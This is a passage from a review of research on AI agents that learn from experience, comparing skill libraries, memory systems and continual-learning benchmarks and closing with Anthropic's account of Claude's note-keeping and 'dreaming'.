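| MUSE, the 47 tasks for which it wrote a skill | 74.9 | 81.2 | 85.2 |

The bottom row covers only the tasks for which MUSE produced a usable skill, so it doesn't show that MUSE writes better skills than people do. MUSE produced no usable skill for the other 28 tasks, and the totals imply that it scored zero on them without skills. With human-written skills, it scored about 24% on them, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the benefit of human skills over the whole set. MUSE's own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do at least some of the time, but human-written skills also helped with tasks it could not do.

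Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the same task that had produced it. One task asks for a cruise-control program that meets limits on overshoot and response time. MUSE passed in two of five runs without skills, then wrote a skill called `implement-acc-simulation` for its later attempts at the same task. Since a skill can include working code, some of the gain may come from leaked answers. The skills raised the score of Hermes, another agent running on GPT-5.5, from 59.0% to 82.8% on the 47 tasks. This shows that the skills contain useful information about those tasks, but not whether they would help with others.

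Extra computation doesn't explain MUSE's gain, because its skills cut the typical run from 579,000 tokens to 499,000. Writing a skill takes 364,000 tokens, but using it five times saves more than that. Codex's skills, by contrast, nearly tripled the tokens it used per run on the tasks they covered, for a gain of under 3 points over the whole set. Codex might have gained as much by using those tokens for extra attempts.

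### Robot libraries with repeated use

*SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) tested libraries under stricter controls. Its agents write programs that control simulated robots, and save useful code and notes for later tasks. After each task, a separate judge runs the final program from ten starting positions that the agent has never seen. The study compared three conditions with the same total working time: the best of three short attempts, one long session with an empty library, and one long session with a library from earlier tasks. Comparing the first two shows the effect of a longer session, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the library.

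The table gives success rates in per cent on RoboLab, the hardest of their five groups of tasks.

| Model | Three short attempts | One long session | Long session with library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |

Kimi-k3 scored 45.5 points more with a library than with three short attempts, but over half of that gain came from the longer session. In the short attempts, it often ran out of time before submitting any program. The remaining 21.8 points came from the library. On one task, its program without a library failed from all ten starting positions because the gripper landed on top of a banana. With a library, its program called a skill from an earlier task to find the banana's long axis and grip across it, and succeeded from all ten.

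Across all models and groups of tasks, the library added 12 points on average where a model already succeeded 30% to 80% of the time. It added 3 points below that range, because weak models saved little worth reusing, and about 1 point above it, because strong models had little room to improve.

In such tests, lucky successes can easily be mistaken for learning. Wang and colleagues took tasks on which a model had scored zero in two runs without a library. In a third run, the model scored above zero 22.5% of the time without a library and 32.5% of the time with one. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all of the 32.5% would have seemed to come from the library, but about two-thirds of those successes would probably have happened without it.

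Swapping libraries between models gives the best evidence that a library's contents matter. GPT-5.6-sol scored 42.4% with its own library, 55.7% with Kimi-k3's and 60.6% with Opus 5's. The model and the tasks were the same, so merely having a library can't explain the difference. GPT-5.6-sol had mostly saved ways to locate particular objects, while Kimi-k3's library held general routines for gripping. The swap shows that knowledge can pass between models, but GPT-5.6-sol still did worse with its own experience than with none.

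Stored mistakes can also lower a score. In another experiment, agents practised without a judge and had to decide for themselves whether they had succeeded. In one run, Opus 5 wrote and saved a faulty success detector. It reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them, so the agent kept stopping too early. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without the faulty detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

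Wang and colleagues also counted how often programs reused skills. In the first half of RoboLab, Opus 5's programs imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times over three runs, so 458 of the imports were repeats. One skill for gripping the rim of a bowl, which the agent wrote because the bowl was wider than the gripper, appeared in 66 later programs.

### Why reuse appeared in one case and not the other

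How often stored skills are reused depends partly on the model. About half of Opus 5's RoboLab programs and two-fifths of Kimi-k3's used skills that the model had written in a different simulator. The other three models almost never reused skills this way, although they faced the same tasks and the researchers counted reuse in the same way. General ability can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6-sol, one of those three, did better than Kimi-k3 when neither had a library.

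The tasks probably matter too. Most of the robot tasks involve gripping and moving objects, so one good routine can work for dozens of them. Math competition problems have less in common, and a capable model already knows the standard results.

The counts also measure different things. A program can import a long function with one line, but LEGO-Prover has to write out a lemma again in each new proof that uses it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted only successful proofs, whereas a robot program can import a skill and still fail, or succeed without needing it. Nobody in these studies ran LEGO-Prover with a 2026 model or tested Opus 5 on unrelated robot tasks, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes to the difference.

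*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, offers further evidence that results depend on the tasks. Hu studied agents that see each task only once, starting with ACE, the itemised playbook with which Zhang and colleagues had obtained large gains on AppWorld, where many tasks involve the same apps. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied test of tool use, the playbook did not consistently outperform an agent that learned nothing. Hu also gave the part of the system that writes the playbook its own memory, so that it might get better at writing lessons. Neither of two versions of this design reliably beat ordinary ACE, and with a smaller model, one of them produced a much longer playbook and a lower score.

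Hu could not establish why ACE failed to help on Toolathlon, but found a possible reason by examining 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also showed good evidence of a mistake by the agent. An agent that tries to learn from failing such a task may write a lesson about a mistake it didn't make. Hu chose these tasks because agents often failed them, so the proportion can't be generalized to the whole benchmark.

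### One skill, a library or a learning procedure

According to Zhang, many apparent contradictions in this literature arise because researchers say that "skills help" after measuring different effects. Some measure the effect of opening a particular skill at a particular moment, others the effect of giving the agent a whole library, and others the effect of a complete learning procedure, including the order of the tasks, the rules for saving skills and the computation it uses.

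The effect of a single skill is the hardest to measure, because the agent chooses when to open it. Zhang gives an example in which a skill is useless and the agent succeeds half the time with or without it. If the agent happens to open the skill only in runs that are going to succeed, those runs have a success rate of 100%, while separate runs of the same tasks without the skill have a rate of 50%. The skill seems to add 50 percentage points, although it has no effect. Cho and Park (2026) found a similar problem in real data from 17 models. The models tended to retrieve skills on easier tasks, so a model could do better on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on tasks where it didn't, even when it did worse on those easier tasks than it had without access to skills.

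A skill library can lower an agent's success rate even if every skill in it is good. Song and Wei (2026) studied 38 combinations of task and model in which each human-written skill had raised the success rate by at least 4 points. When they enlarged the library to 202 skills, success fell by 21 points. They attribute about 14 of those points to the agent choosing the wrong skills. Unless they used separate runs to select the 38 combinations and to measure the drop, the winner's curse will have exaggerated the drop.

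The right comparison for a learning procedure depends on the decision it informs. A company deciding whether to switch on a memory system can compare its agent with and without the system, treating the extra computation as part of the system. A company with a fixed budget needs to know whether spending the same money another way would improve the agent more. Hajimiri and colleagues (2026) asked the second question about three systems for web agents, including Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. They gave a plain agent 15 steps per task instead of 10 and shortened its descriptions of web pages. It matched or beat all three systems in overall success on four parts of WebArena. Computation was only roughly matched, but the plain agent used fewer tokens in most tasks. Some of the WebArena gains that developers report for memory may therefore be achievable without it and with less computation.

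### Skills that help without a call

Counting calls can miss some of a skill's value, because an agent may read a skill, take an idea from it and write its own solution. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in their tests on physical robots, where none of the final programs used the stored library. When Claude Fable 5.1 moved from stacking blocks to spelling words with lettered blocks, about 40% of its code carried over from the earlier program, which an import count would miss. Skills can also affect an agent that never opens them, since their names and descriptions are in its context. Tank and Nama (2026) found tasks that an agent solved without a library and failed with one, although it had not opened any skill. But they ran each task only once per condition, and two identical agents that each succeed half the time will show such a reversal on a quarter of tasks by chance.

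This reply doesn't rescue LEGO-Prover, because the researchers looked for adapted lemmas and found none that helped twice. For other systems, an experiment with four versions of the same agent could settle the matter:

1. The agent has no skills.
2. It sees the names and descriptions of skills but can't open them.
3. It can read the skills in full but can't run their code.
4. It can read and run them.

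Comparing the second and third versions would show how much skills help as examples, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much calling them adds. All four versions would need the same budget and many runs on tasks not used in writing the skills. A fifth version, with irrelevant skills of the same length, would show whether a longer prompt has any effect by itself. Zhang proposes that benchmarks include the second version as standard, alongside agents with no skills and agents with full access.

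Zhang suggests measuring a skill's effect at a given moment by saving the agent's state just before it would open the skill, then continuing from there many times with and without it. This removes the agent's own choice from the comparison. SkillApt, a 2026 system by Guo, comes closest to this method among the studies in the review. It uses pairs of runs with and without a skill to learn which questions justify opening one. On its final test, it opened skills for 31.5% of questions and answered 83.8% of all questions correctly. A system that opened the best-matching skill every time had the same accuracy, so the skill was apparently unnecessary for most questions.

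## Benchmarks that run agents through sequences of tasks

Ablation studies can show that a stored skill helps on certain tasks, but not whether an agent keeps improving as it works. To test that, researchers run the agent through a sequence of tasks and record its score on each one. A rising score alone doesn't show that the agent is learning, because later tasks may be easier.

### Gain, transfer, plasticity and stability

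Gain, the stateful score minus the stateless score, allows for this. But a gain of 0.15 is a modest achievement for an agent that scores 0.40 without experience and a large one for an agent that already scores 0.80. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If the stateless score is 0.40, the stateful score is 0.55 and the maximum is 1, the normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, which means the agent achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. With a stateless score of 0.80, the same 0.15 increase would give a normalised gain of 0.75.

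Research on neural networks supplies two older measures. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after the learner has finished task i, and let b(j) be the score of a learner with no experience. For a stream of T tasks:

forward transfer = average of R(j − 1, j) − b(j), for tasks 2 to T

backward transfer = average of R(T, j) − R(j, j), for tasks 1 to T − 1

If an agent scores 0.50 on its second task and would have scored 0.40 without the first, its forward transfer is 0.10. If its score on the first task then drops from 0.60 to 0.45, its backward transfer is −0.15, meaning it has forgotten something. When every task appears only once, the average gain after the first task equals forward transfer. Measuring backward transfer requires retesting on old tasks, which most of the streams below don't include.

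Asawa and colleagues also split normalised gain into a part for stability and a part for plasticity. They look at the points where the stream changes, for example when the database gets a new layout. On the first task after a change, the agent has only its older knowledge to draw on, so they count the gain there as stability. They count the gain on all other tasks as plasticity. Each part is

share of tasks × average gain on those tasks / (maximum − stateless)

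In a sequence of ten tasks with one change in the middle, two tasks are "first" and eight are not. If the stateless score is 0.40 throughout and the stateful agent averages 0.35 on the two first tasks and 0.60 on the other eight, stability is 0.2 × (−0.05)/0.60, or about −0.02, and plasticity is 0.8 × 0.20/0.60, or about 0.27. Their sum is the normalised gain of 0.25. The agent adapts well, but its old knowledge slightly lowers its score at the change.

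The plasticity and stability scores are not on the same scale, however. In a stream of 40 questions with one change, only two questions count towards stability, and the agent has no experience to use on the first of them, so even perfect recall would barely raise the stability score. The stability scores of two systems on the same stream can be compared, but a system that scores higher on plasticity than on stability isn't necessarily bad at remembering.

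### First attempts

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) describes StreamBench, from 2024, as giving an agent one pass through a shuffled set of tasks and telling it only whether each answer was right. LifelongAgentBench followed in 2025 with linked tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. Later tasks require the same skills as earlier ones, such as particular database or command-line operations.

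Asawa and colleagues object that a capable model already has such skills, so an agent that gets better at standard database commands over a stream of tasks may only be getting used to the task format. Their own benchmark is meant to give agents things to learn that they could not have known in advance.

### Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark, released in June 2026, contains 301 tasks in six domains. A domain has to meet three criteria:

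- **Headroom.** Every system should start well below the maximum, because what it needs to know is specific to this environment.
- **Shared structure.** The tasks have something in common that the agent isn't told but can discover, such as an opponent's habits.
- **A way to learn it.** Earlier tasks produce observations that help with later ones.

These criteria rule out a stream made by chaining tasks from an existing benchmark, because benchmark designers usually tried to make the tasks independent. Two of the researchers reviewed each domain, and then two or three specialists checked that it resembled real work and that experience should help.

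| Domain | Tasks | What the agent can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Software repair | 19 bugs | Where things are in a codebase and how to test it | A second codebase replaces the first |
| Epidemiology | 20 reports | What predicts survival from a fictional disease | Five studies with different variables and biases |
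| Database queries | 40 questions | Table layout, codes and units | Migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategies of three opponents | Opponents alternate, and two return |
| Sales forecasting | 12 forecasts | Growth rates by product and city | The visible shop rotates |

Only the database migration makes old knowledge false. In the radio task, for example, the full set of channels stays the same, and the agent only sees more of it over time.

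Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. The simplest memory carries the whole conversation into the next task's context. With "Notepad", the model maintains its own notes. Mem0, a commercial system, extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. The table shows the systems built on the two most tested models, with the cost of one pass through all six domains.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
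|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

The best system kept everything in context and captured a quarter of the available gain. ACE, the itemised playbook, cost the most and captured a third as much as the best system. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats dedicated memory holds for ACE and the notepads but not for Mem0, which did just as well as plain context with the same model at the same price. These streams are also short enough for most of the history to fit in the context, whereas the history of an agent that works for a year would not fit.

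Claude Code did best on the database questions. It averaged 0.55 per question, compared with about 0.21 without state, capturing 43.6% of the available gain. In the run that Asawa and colleagues plot for Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, the stateless agent often scored zero on a question, while the stateful one seldom did. This suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding failure rather than from reaching correct answers with slightly fewer queries.

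Experience also made some agents perform worse. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) over 120 poker hands when it played without notes from earlier hands, but only 115 when it had a notepad. In sales forecasting, one agent decided from a single round of feedback that it had overestimated sales in New York, and flattened its five-year forecast for a bed frame. A round later, it decided it had underestimated them and forecast growth of about 16% a year, although the true growth rates had stayed the same. In the fifteenth epidemiology report, an agent gave 28 of 36 patient groups the same survival figures because the current study lacked the variables that defined those groups, even though earlier studies had included them.

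The epidemiology results also show a weakness of gain as a measure. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system, but its reports were still worse than ones that gave every group the study's average, because its stateless reports had been even worse. A harness that works badly without its memory will show a large gain when the memory is switched on, so readers need to consider the gain alongside the score itself.

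Another weakness is that Asawa and colleagues' error margins for gain leave out chance variation in the baseline, because they ran each stateless baseline only once. They ran each stateful system five times, except Codex, which ran once, and shuffled the order of tasks where they could. In poker, GPT-5.4's stateless winnings ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds depending on the harness, a wider spread than most of the gains.

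Nobody has posted results for newer models. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed the same 12 systems, and the newest Claude model among them was Opus 4.7. The leaderboard's figures had been revised slightly, with Claude Code and plain context now tied at 24.1%.

Later work suggests that some memory systems may have done poorly because they stored lessons without checking them. Suresh and colleagues built a system that queries the database to check a lesson before storing it, and they report higher scores and less repeated exploration with GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An agent can't tell from a trajectory alone whether a lesson is correct or still current, so a memory system that stores unchecked lessons will pass on some false ones.

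### Controlling how tasks are related

An agent may fail to improve over a stream of tasks because its memory is poor or because the earlier tasks contain nothing useful for the later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by using two kinds of stream. Controlled streams ensure that part of an earlier solution, some evidence or a workflow will be useful later, while naive streams have no such guarantee. The tasks cover coding, research and language reasoning.

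The memory designs differed little on the naive streams but more clearly in plasticity on the controlled streams. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes lowered the score. This fits the finding that almost nothing in the mathematics libraries was reused.

A controlled stream measures what a memory can do under favourable conditions, while a naive one is probably closer to the mixed work of a general assistant, so a developer would want both results. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) takes the controlled approach to tasks in physical environments. The agent completes two basic tasks and then attempts a harder one that combines them, and the benchmark compares this attempt with one made without the practice.

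### Professional work in five levels

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, has far more realistic tasks. More than 50 professionals wrote the 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. In one, a chip team uses an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent has to work out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, measure the effect of one bug, adapt the fixes to the old core, check its security and write a notice for customers. It must pass each assignment to reach the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures.

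A level has about 27 checklist items on average, and the agent must satisfy all of them. A second agent grades by inspecting the submitted files and the state of the simulated applications. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of items in a validation sample.

The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. When it could read feedback on a failed submission and try once more, it passed 47.7% of the levels and passed all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. That run cost $721. Across all 17 systems, the median improvement from feedback and a second try was 5.3 points.

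The low rate for complete tasks may not reflect a failure to sustain learning. Of 120 tasks, Opus 5 passed the first level in 103, the second in 68, the third in 47, the fourth in 40 and the fifth in 28. Once it had reached a level, it passed between 66% and 86% of the time, with no steady decline. An agent that learned nothing, forgot nothing and had a constant 75% chance at every level would pass 46% of levels and finish 24% of tasks, close to Opus 5's 48% and 23%. The scores are consistent with at least two explanations. Later levels have longer checklists, so Opus 5 may have learned enough to offset the extra difficulty, or the tasks in which it reached those levels may have been easier.

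The exam's developers acknowledge that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require running the same agent on the same tasks with its harness reset before each one. No such run exists. Even a reset would not fully isolate that effect, because files and application records carry over between the levels of a task, so an agent with no memory could still open a spreadsheet it made earlier.

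The harness matters. With the same six models, feedback and a second try, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of levels on average and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Better memory could explain the gap, but so could better tools or instructions. As it stands, the exam is a demanding test of connected professional work, but it doesn't separate learning from prior ability.

### Puzzles that come back

By contrast, Lenton and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark requires no professional knowledge. It uses ARC puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

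The main stream has 200 puzzles, built from 25 rules that each appear eight times. Dozens of puzzles may pass before a rule returns, and it always returns with a new grid, so the agent can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer. The penalties are 1 point for each example the agent asks to see, 1 for each wrong answer, and 16 for failing the puzzle.

For the share of possible learning that an agent achieved, Lenton and colleagues compare it with a reset run and with an imaginary agent that has perfect memory:

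share learned = (reset cost − actual cost) / (reset cost − perfect-memory cost)

The perfect agent uses as much of its budget as the reset agent the first time it meets each rule, and none afterwards. Suppose the reset agent uses 40% of its budget on every puzzle. One puzzle in eight introduces a new rule, so the perfect agent would use 5% on average. An agent that uses 26% has learned (40 − 26)/(40 − 5), or 40%, of what it could have.

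After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent and test it twice. They use new grids for the 25 familiar rules to measure memory, and 100 rules it has never seen to measure whether it has become a better solver in general. The table shows how much of the reset agent's cost each method saved with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

| What the agent keeps | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
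| Every example it has paid for, replayed automatically | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Its own notes, in an ordinary agent harness | −1% | −1% |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert guidance for both models | 34% | No measurable saving |
| Weights trained on the stronger model's moves | 57% | 29% |

Without specific instructions, the harness learned nothing, and replaying old examples worked much better. The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but its harness selected the six notes to show before the next puzzle was known. The right note appeared only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle type returned. When instructed to write, test and save a program for each rule, GLM saved 74% on familiar rules. The harness could therefore store useful programs, but the model didn't create them unprompted.

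Only weight training helped on new rules. In each round the small model attempted puzzles, and training moved it towards what GLM would have done in the same situations. Some of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, which the untrained model did badly. The untrained model solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup without coding tools. After training, it solved 47 to 52, more than it had in either setup, so it must also have learned something about the puzzles.

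This benchmark separates learning from prior ability more cleanly than any of the others, since it has a reset run, fresh puzzles on every return and a test on new rules. Its comparison of notes with weights is also fairer than most, because the same teacher supplied both. But the experiments used small models and abstract puzzles, and the successful training needed a stronger teacher. Ordinary RL and self-distillation, which don't need one, failed. Real workplaces may also give agents more facts worth writing down than a grid puzzle does.

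### Thirty simulated workdays

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial harnesses on the 30-day office simulation that Xia and colleagues built for MetaClaw. SCLATE is Apple software that runs unmodified agents on a simulated clock. The clock skips nights and idle hours, so the simulation's 40 calendar days take about six real hours. Memory systems that tidy their files overnight therefore run as they would in normal use.

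Ten models answered the same 346 questions with up to ten combinations of harness and memory. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten models.

| Memory | Claude Code | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 50.2% |
| The harness's own | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| Own plus Mem0 | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Own plus Hindsight | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Own plus GBrain | 66.8% | – |

Every model did better with memory than without it, in both harnesses. Jung and colleagues stress that an extra memory system doesn't reliably beat the harness's own. It scored higher in 38 of 50 comparisons and lower in 11. Each combination ran only once, on 346 questions, so chance can easily produce a difference of several points between two runs. On average, an extra system seems to add about 6 points in Claude Code and little in Hermes, whose built-in memory was stronger on this task.

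In the condition without memory, agents could still search the transcripts of earlier sessions, so the runs were not fully stateless. Most agents rarely did this, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did so regularly, and it was the most accurate model without memory, at 63.9% in Claude Code and 73.4% in Hermes. The table therefore understates how much past experience helped Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Jung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the first 20 days, with a larger model as its teacher, and tested it on the last ten. In five of six setups, accuracy rose by 7.6 to 11.8 points from a base of only 8% to 10%. Two of those five had no memory system, so the model had learned to do the work better, not just to use its memory. With Hindsight, a memory system that uses the same model to write its memories, training also raised the share of stored facts that mentioned one of the simulation's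 five procedural rules from 24% to 41%.

### Research against the clock

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave agents machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding the equation behind noisy data, in streams of three to five related problems. The stateful agent kept its conversation and files from one problem to the next. Agents had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and submit solutions, then had to choose one submission as final. The researchers scored every submission on hidden data afterwards.

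Besides the final score, they measured how early good solutions arrived:

efficiency = average, over the whole time budget, of the best score so far

Suppose a stateful agent reaches a score of 0.80 after 6 of its 30 minutes and never improves on it. Its efficiency is 0.80 × 24/30, or 0.64. A reset agent that takes 15 minutes to reach the same final score has an efficiency of 0.40, which is 0.24 lower.

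The real results look much like this. The table shows stateful minus stateless scores, in points out of 100.

| Agent's model | First solution | Efficiency | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

A quarter of the way through the time budget, the stateful agents led by 24.0 points on average, but the reset agents then caught up, and the lead was only 1.2 points at the deadline. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions when it kept its experience. It was also the weakest of the five models without experience, so it had the most room to improve.

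Qin and colleagues then looked for the source of the early lead. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner when it kept its state, and Sonnet 4.6 8.6 minutes sooner. When the researchers measured time from each run's first working solution and subtracted that solution's score, the stateful advantage became negative for every agent. Experience helped the agents reach a working solution sooner but didn't make them better at improving it.

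An agent can start quickly by reusing code without understanding the earlier problem. To test for understanding, the researchers started a fresh session for each problem in a series on energy forecasting and passed on only written "insight cards". Each card states a claim from earlier experiments, the evidence for it, when it applies and what to do. One group of runs received cards from the same series, another received cards from an unrelated series, and a third received none.

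Relevant cards led to better first solutions than unrelated cards did for Opus 5 (by 2.6 points), GPT-5.6-Sol (3.9) and GPT-5.4 (5.9), but lowered efficiency for all three. For Sonnet 4.6, relevant cards made the first solution 2.9 points worse and efficiency 25.6 points better. Relevance made little difference to the final solution or slightly harmed it. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final solution about as much as relevant ones did, compared with no cards. So at least part of the benefit came from something other than the cards' particular insights, perhaps from general advice on how to run experiments.

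A relevant card can hurt performance. In the logs, Sonnet 4.6 received very specific advice to use a weaker type of forecasting model and stuck to it.

Nearly every comparison in these small experiments rests on a single pair of runs. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol, efficiency gains varied by up to 7.1 points, more than that model's average gain. The large gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are probably real, but GPT-5.4's 3-point gain may well be noise.

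### How the designs compare

| | Reset run | Length of stream | Order of tasks | Stateful runs | Old knowledge becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Yes, once per system | 12 to 120 tasks | Partly shuffled | 5 | In the database domain |
| Continual Learning Exam | No | 120 tasks of up to five levels | Fixed | 1 per submission rule | Not by design |
| Continual-ARC | Yes | 200 puzzles | Fixed | Mostly 1, with each test played 4 times | No |
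| SCLATE's office test | Partial | 346 questions | Fixed | 1 | Not its focus |
| Continual AutoResearch | Yes | 3 to 5 tasks | Fixed | Mostly 1 | No |

Task order deserves more attention than it gets. LifeMem's score fell by more than four points when its developers shuffled the training tasks, so a result from one fixed order may not hold for another. A fixed order does give every system the same experience. Researchers could run several orders several times each to see whether a high score came from a good memory or a favorable order, but the extra runs would raise the cost. One pass through Continual Learning Bench cost between $8 and $63 per system, and the exam cost up to $721.

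Across these benchmarks, elaborate memory often fails to beat simpler methods. Plain context matched or beat the dedicated memory systems, and replayed examples beat an agent's own notes. Another shared finding is that experience helps most at the start of a task, or when the agent would otherwise fail. A company that pays by the minute or query can save money with a stateful agent even if the agent's final answers are no better.

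Results on the two benchmarks differ on whether an ordinary harness with memory learns at all. Built-in memory added 13 or 14 points on average in the office simulation but usually added nothing on the ARC puzzles. The most likely reason is that the agent had to remember different things. The same five procedural rules recur throughout the office tasks, so an agent can write them down once and use them every day. Each ARC puzzle type has its own rule, which the agent has to discover, store in a usable form and find again dozens of puzzles later. If this explanation is right, built-in memory should help an office assistant that follows house rules more than one that handles many rare kinds of problem.

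Hardly any of this work tests agents that update their weights. The main systems in Continual Learning Bench, the exam and Continual AutoResearch all kept their weights fixed. Continual-ARC and SCLATE trained models of 9 and 4 billion parameters with help from a stronger teacher. Fallah and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model without a teacher, on a stream of 100 scenarios of the same kind. None of these streams tests a weight-updating agent on anything like the database migration, where it would have to stop using a price column it had learned to trust.

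## Evidence from deployed agents and long runs

The benchmarks run agents through a few hundred tasks at most, while deployed agents can work for months. Cursor, the code editor company, says its code-completion model handles over 400 million requests a day. Most public information about how deployed agents learn comes from the companies that sell them. Some companies report controlled comparisons, while others only describe a feature and say it helps.

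### Claude's notes on the database task

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), the most detailed disclosure, covers knowledge that Claude gains from its work and keeps between sessions. This excludes changes to the weights, learning within one conversation, and the summaries Claude writes to continue when its context fills up. Claude builds this memory by writing notes while it works. Between sessions, it can also reread its logs and then correct and reorganise its notes, a process Anthropic calls "dreaming".

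One experiment used the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. Claude started each question in a new session with only a directory of notes from earlier sessions. After answering, it learned the correct answer and could write another note. The table shows average scores from 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the post. The last column gives the normalised gain.

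| Model | Without notes | With notes | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |

The newer models gained less from notes because they did better without them. Opus 5.5 without notes scored higher than the 0.55 that Sonnet 4.6 averaged with Claude Code's memory in the benchmark's own tests, although the harnesses differ.

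The notes changed from one model generation to the next, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the cycle of recording a failure, guessing the cause, testing the guess and turning the result into a rule. Most of its entries contained a rule, an explanation of how the model had checked it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about traps.

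Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 benefited from a memory folder when told only that it existed. Both lost most of the gain when told to record only failures. This is probably because a correct answer confirms which tables and codes to use, and an agent that records only failures doesn't save that information. Such an agent also records less as it improves. In ReasoningBank's tests on shopping websites, lessons from successes alone produced most of the benefit, which fits this explanation.

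Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, whereas Sonnet 5 did so about nine times in ten. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. So a memory system that seems useless with one model may only need a sentence of instruction, and a detailed rule that helps a weak model may hold back a stronger one.

### 413 files and one badge

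In a second experiment, Claude kept notes in a folder while playing *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which badges mark progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had written nine files in two folders, plus an overview file, and won four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 kept a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. These records went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time managing them. Around step 10,000 it started its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game.

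In its notebook, Fable 5 stored plans, routes and rules it had worked out, and left out whatever the screen already showed, such as its money and position. It wrote one rule after failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, usually one of the easiest Pokémon to catch. The rule was to change the timing of the button presses after three failures, and Fable 5 noted that this had worked at once. But catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so a single success after seven failures is weak evidence for the rule.

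机器之心 reports that Opus 5.5, which kept a similarly small set of notes, finished the game. This doesn't show that better notes caused the progress, because the newer models are better at nearly everything. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, Fable 5 also finished a related game, *Pokémon FireRed*, with a minimal harness that used only the screen, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra help. Swapping the models' note folders would be a better test. If Fable 5 slowed down when given Sonnet 3.7's 413 files, that would clearly show that the notes matter.

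### Dreaming about Mount Moon

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic added dreaming to its service for running agents, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. According to a transcript of an Anthropic talk by washi4, agents' notes had been going stale, and agents working in the same environment had been repeating one another's mistakes because each saw only its own sessions.

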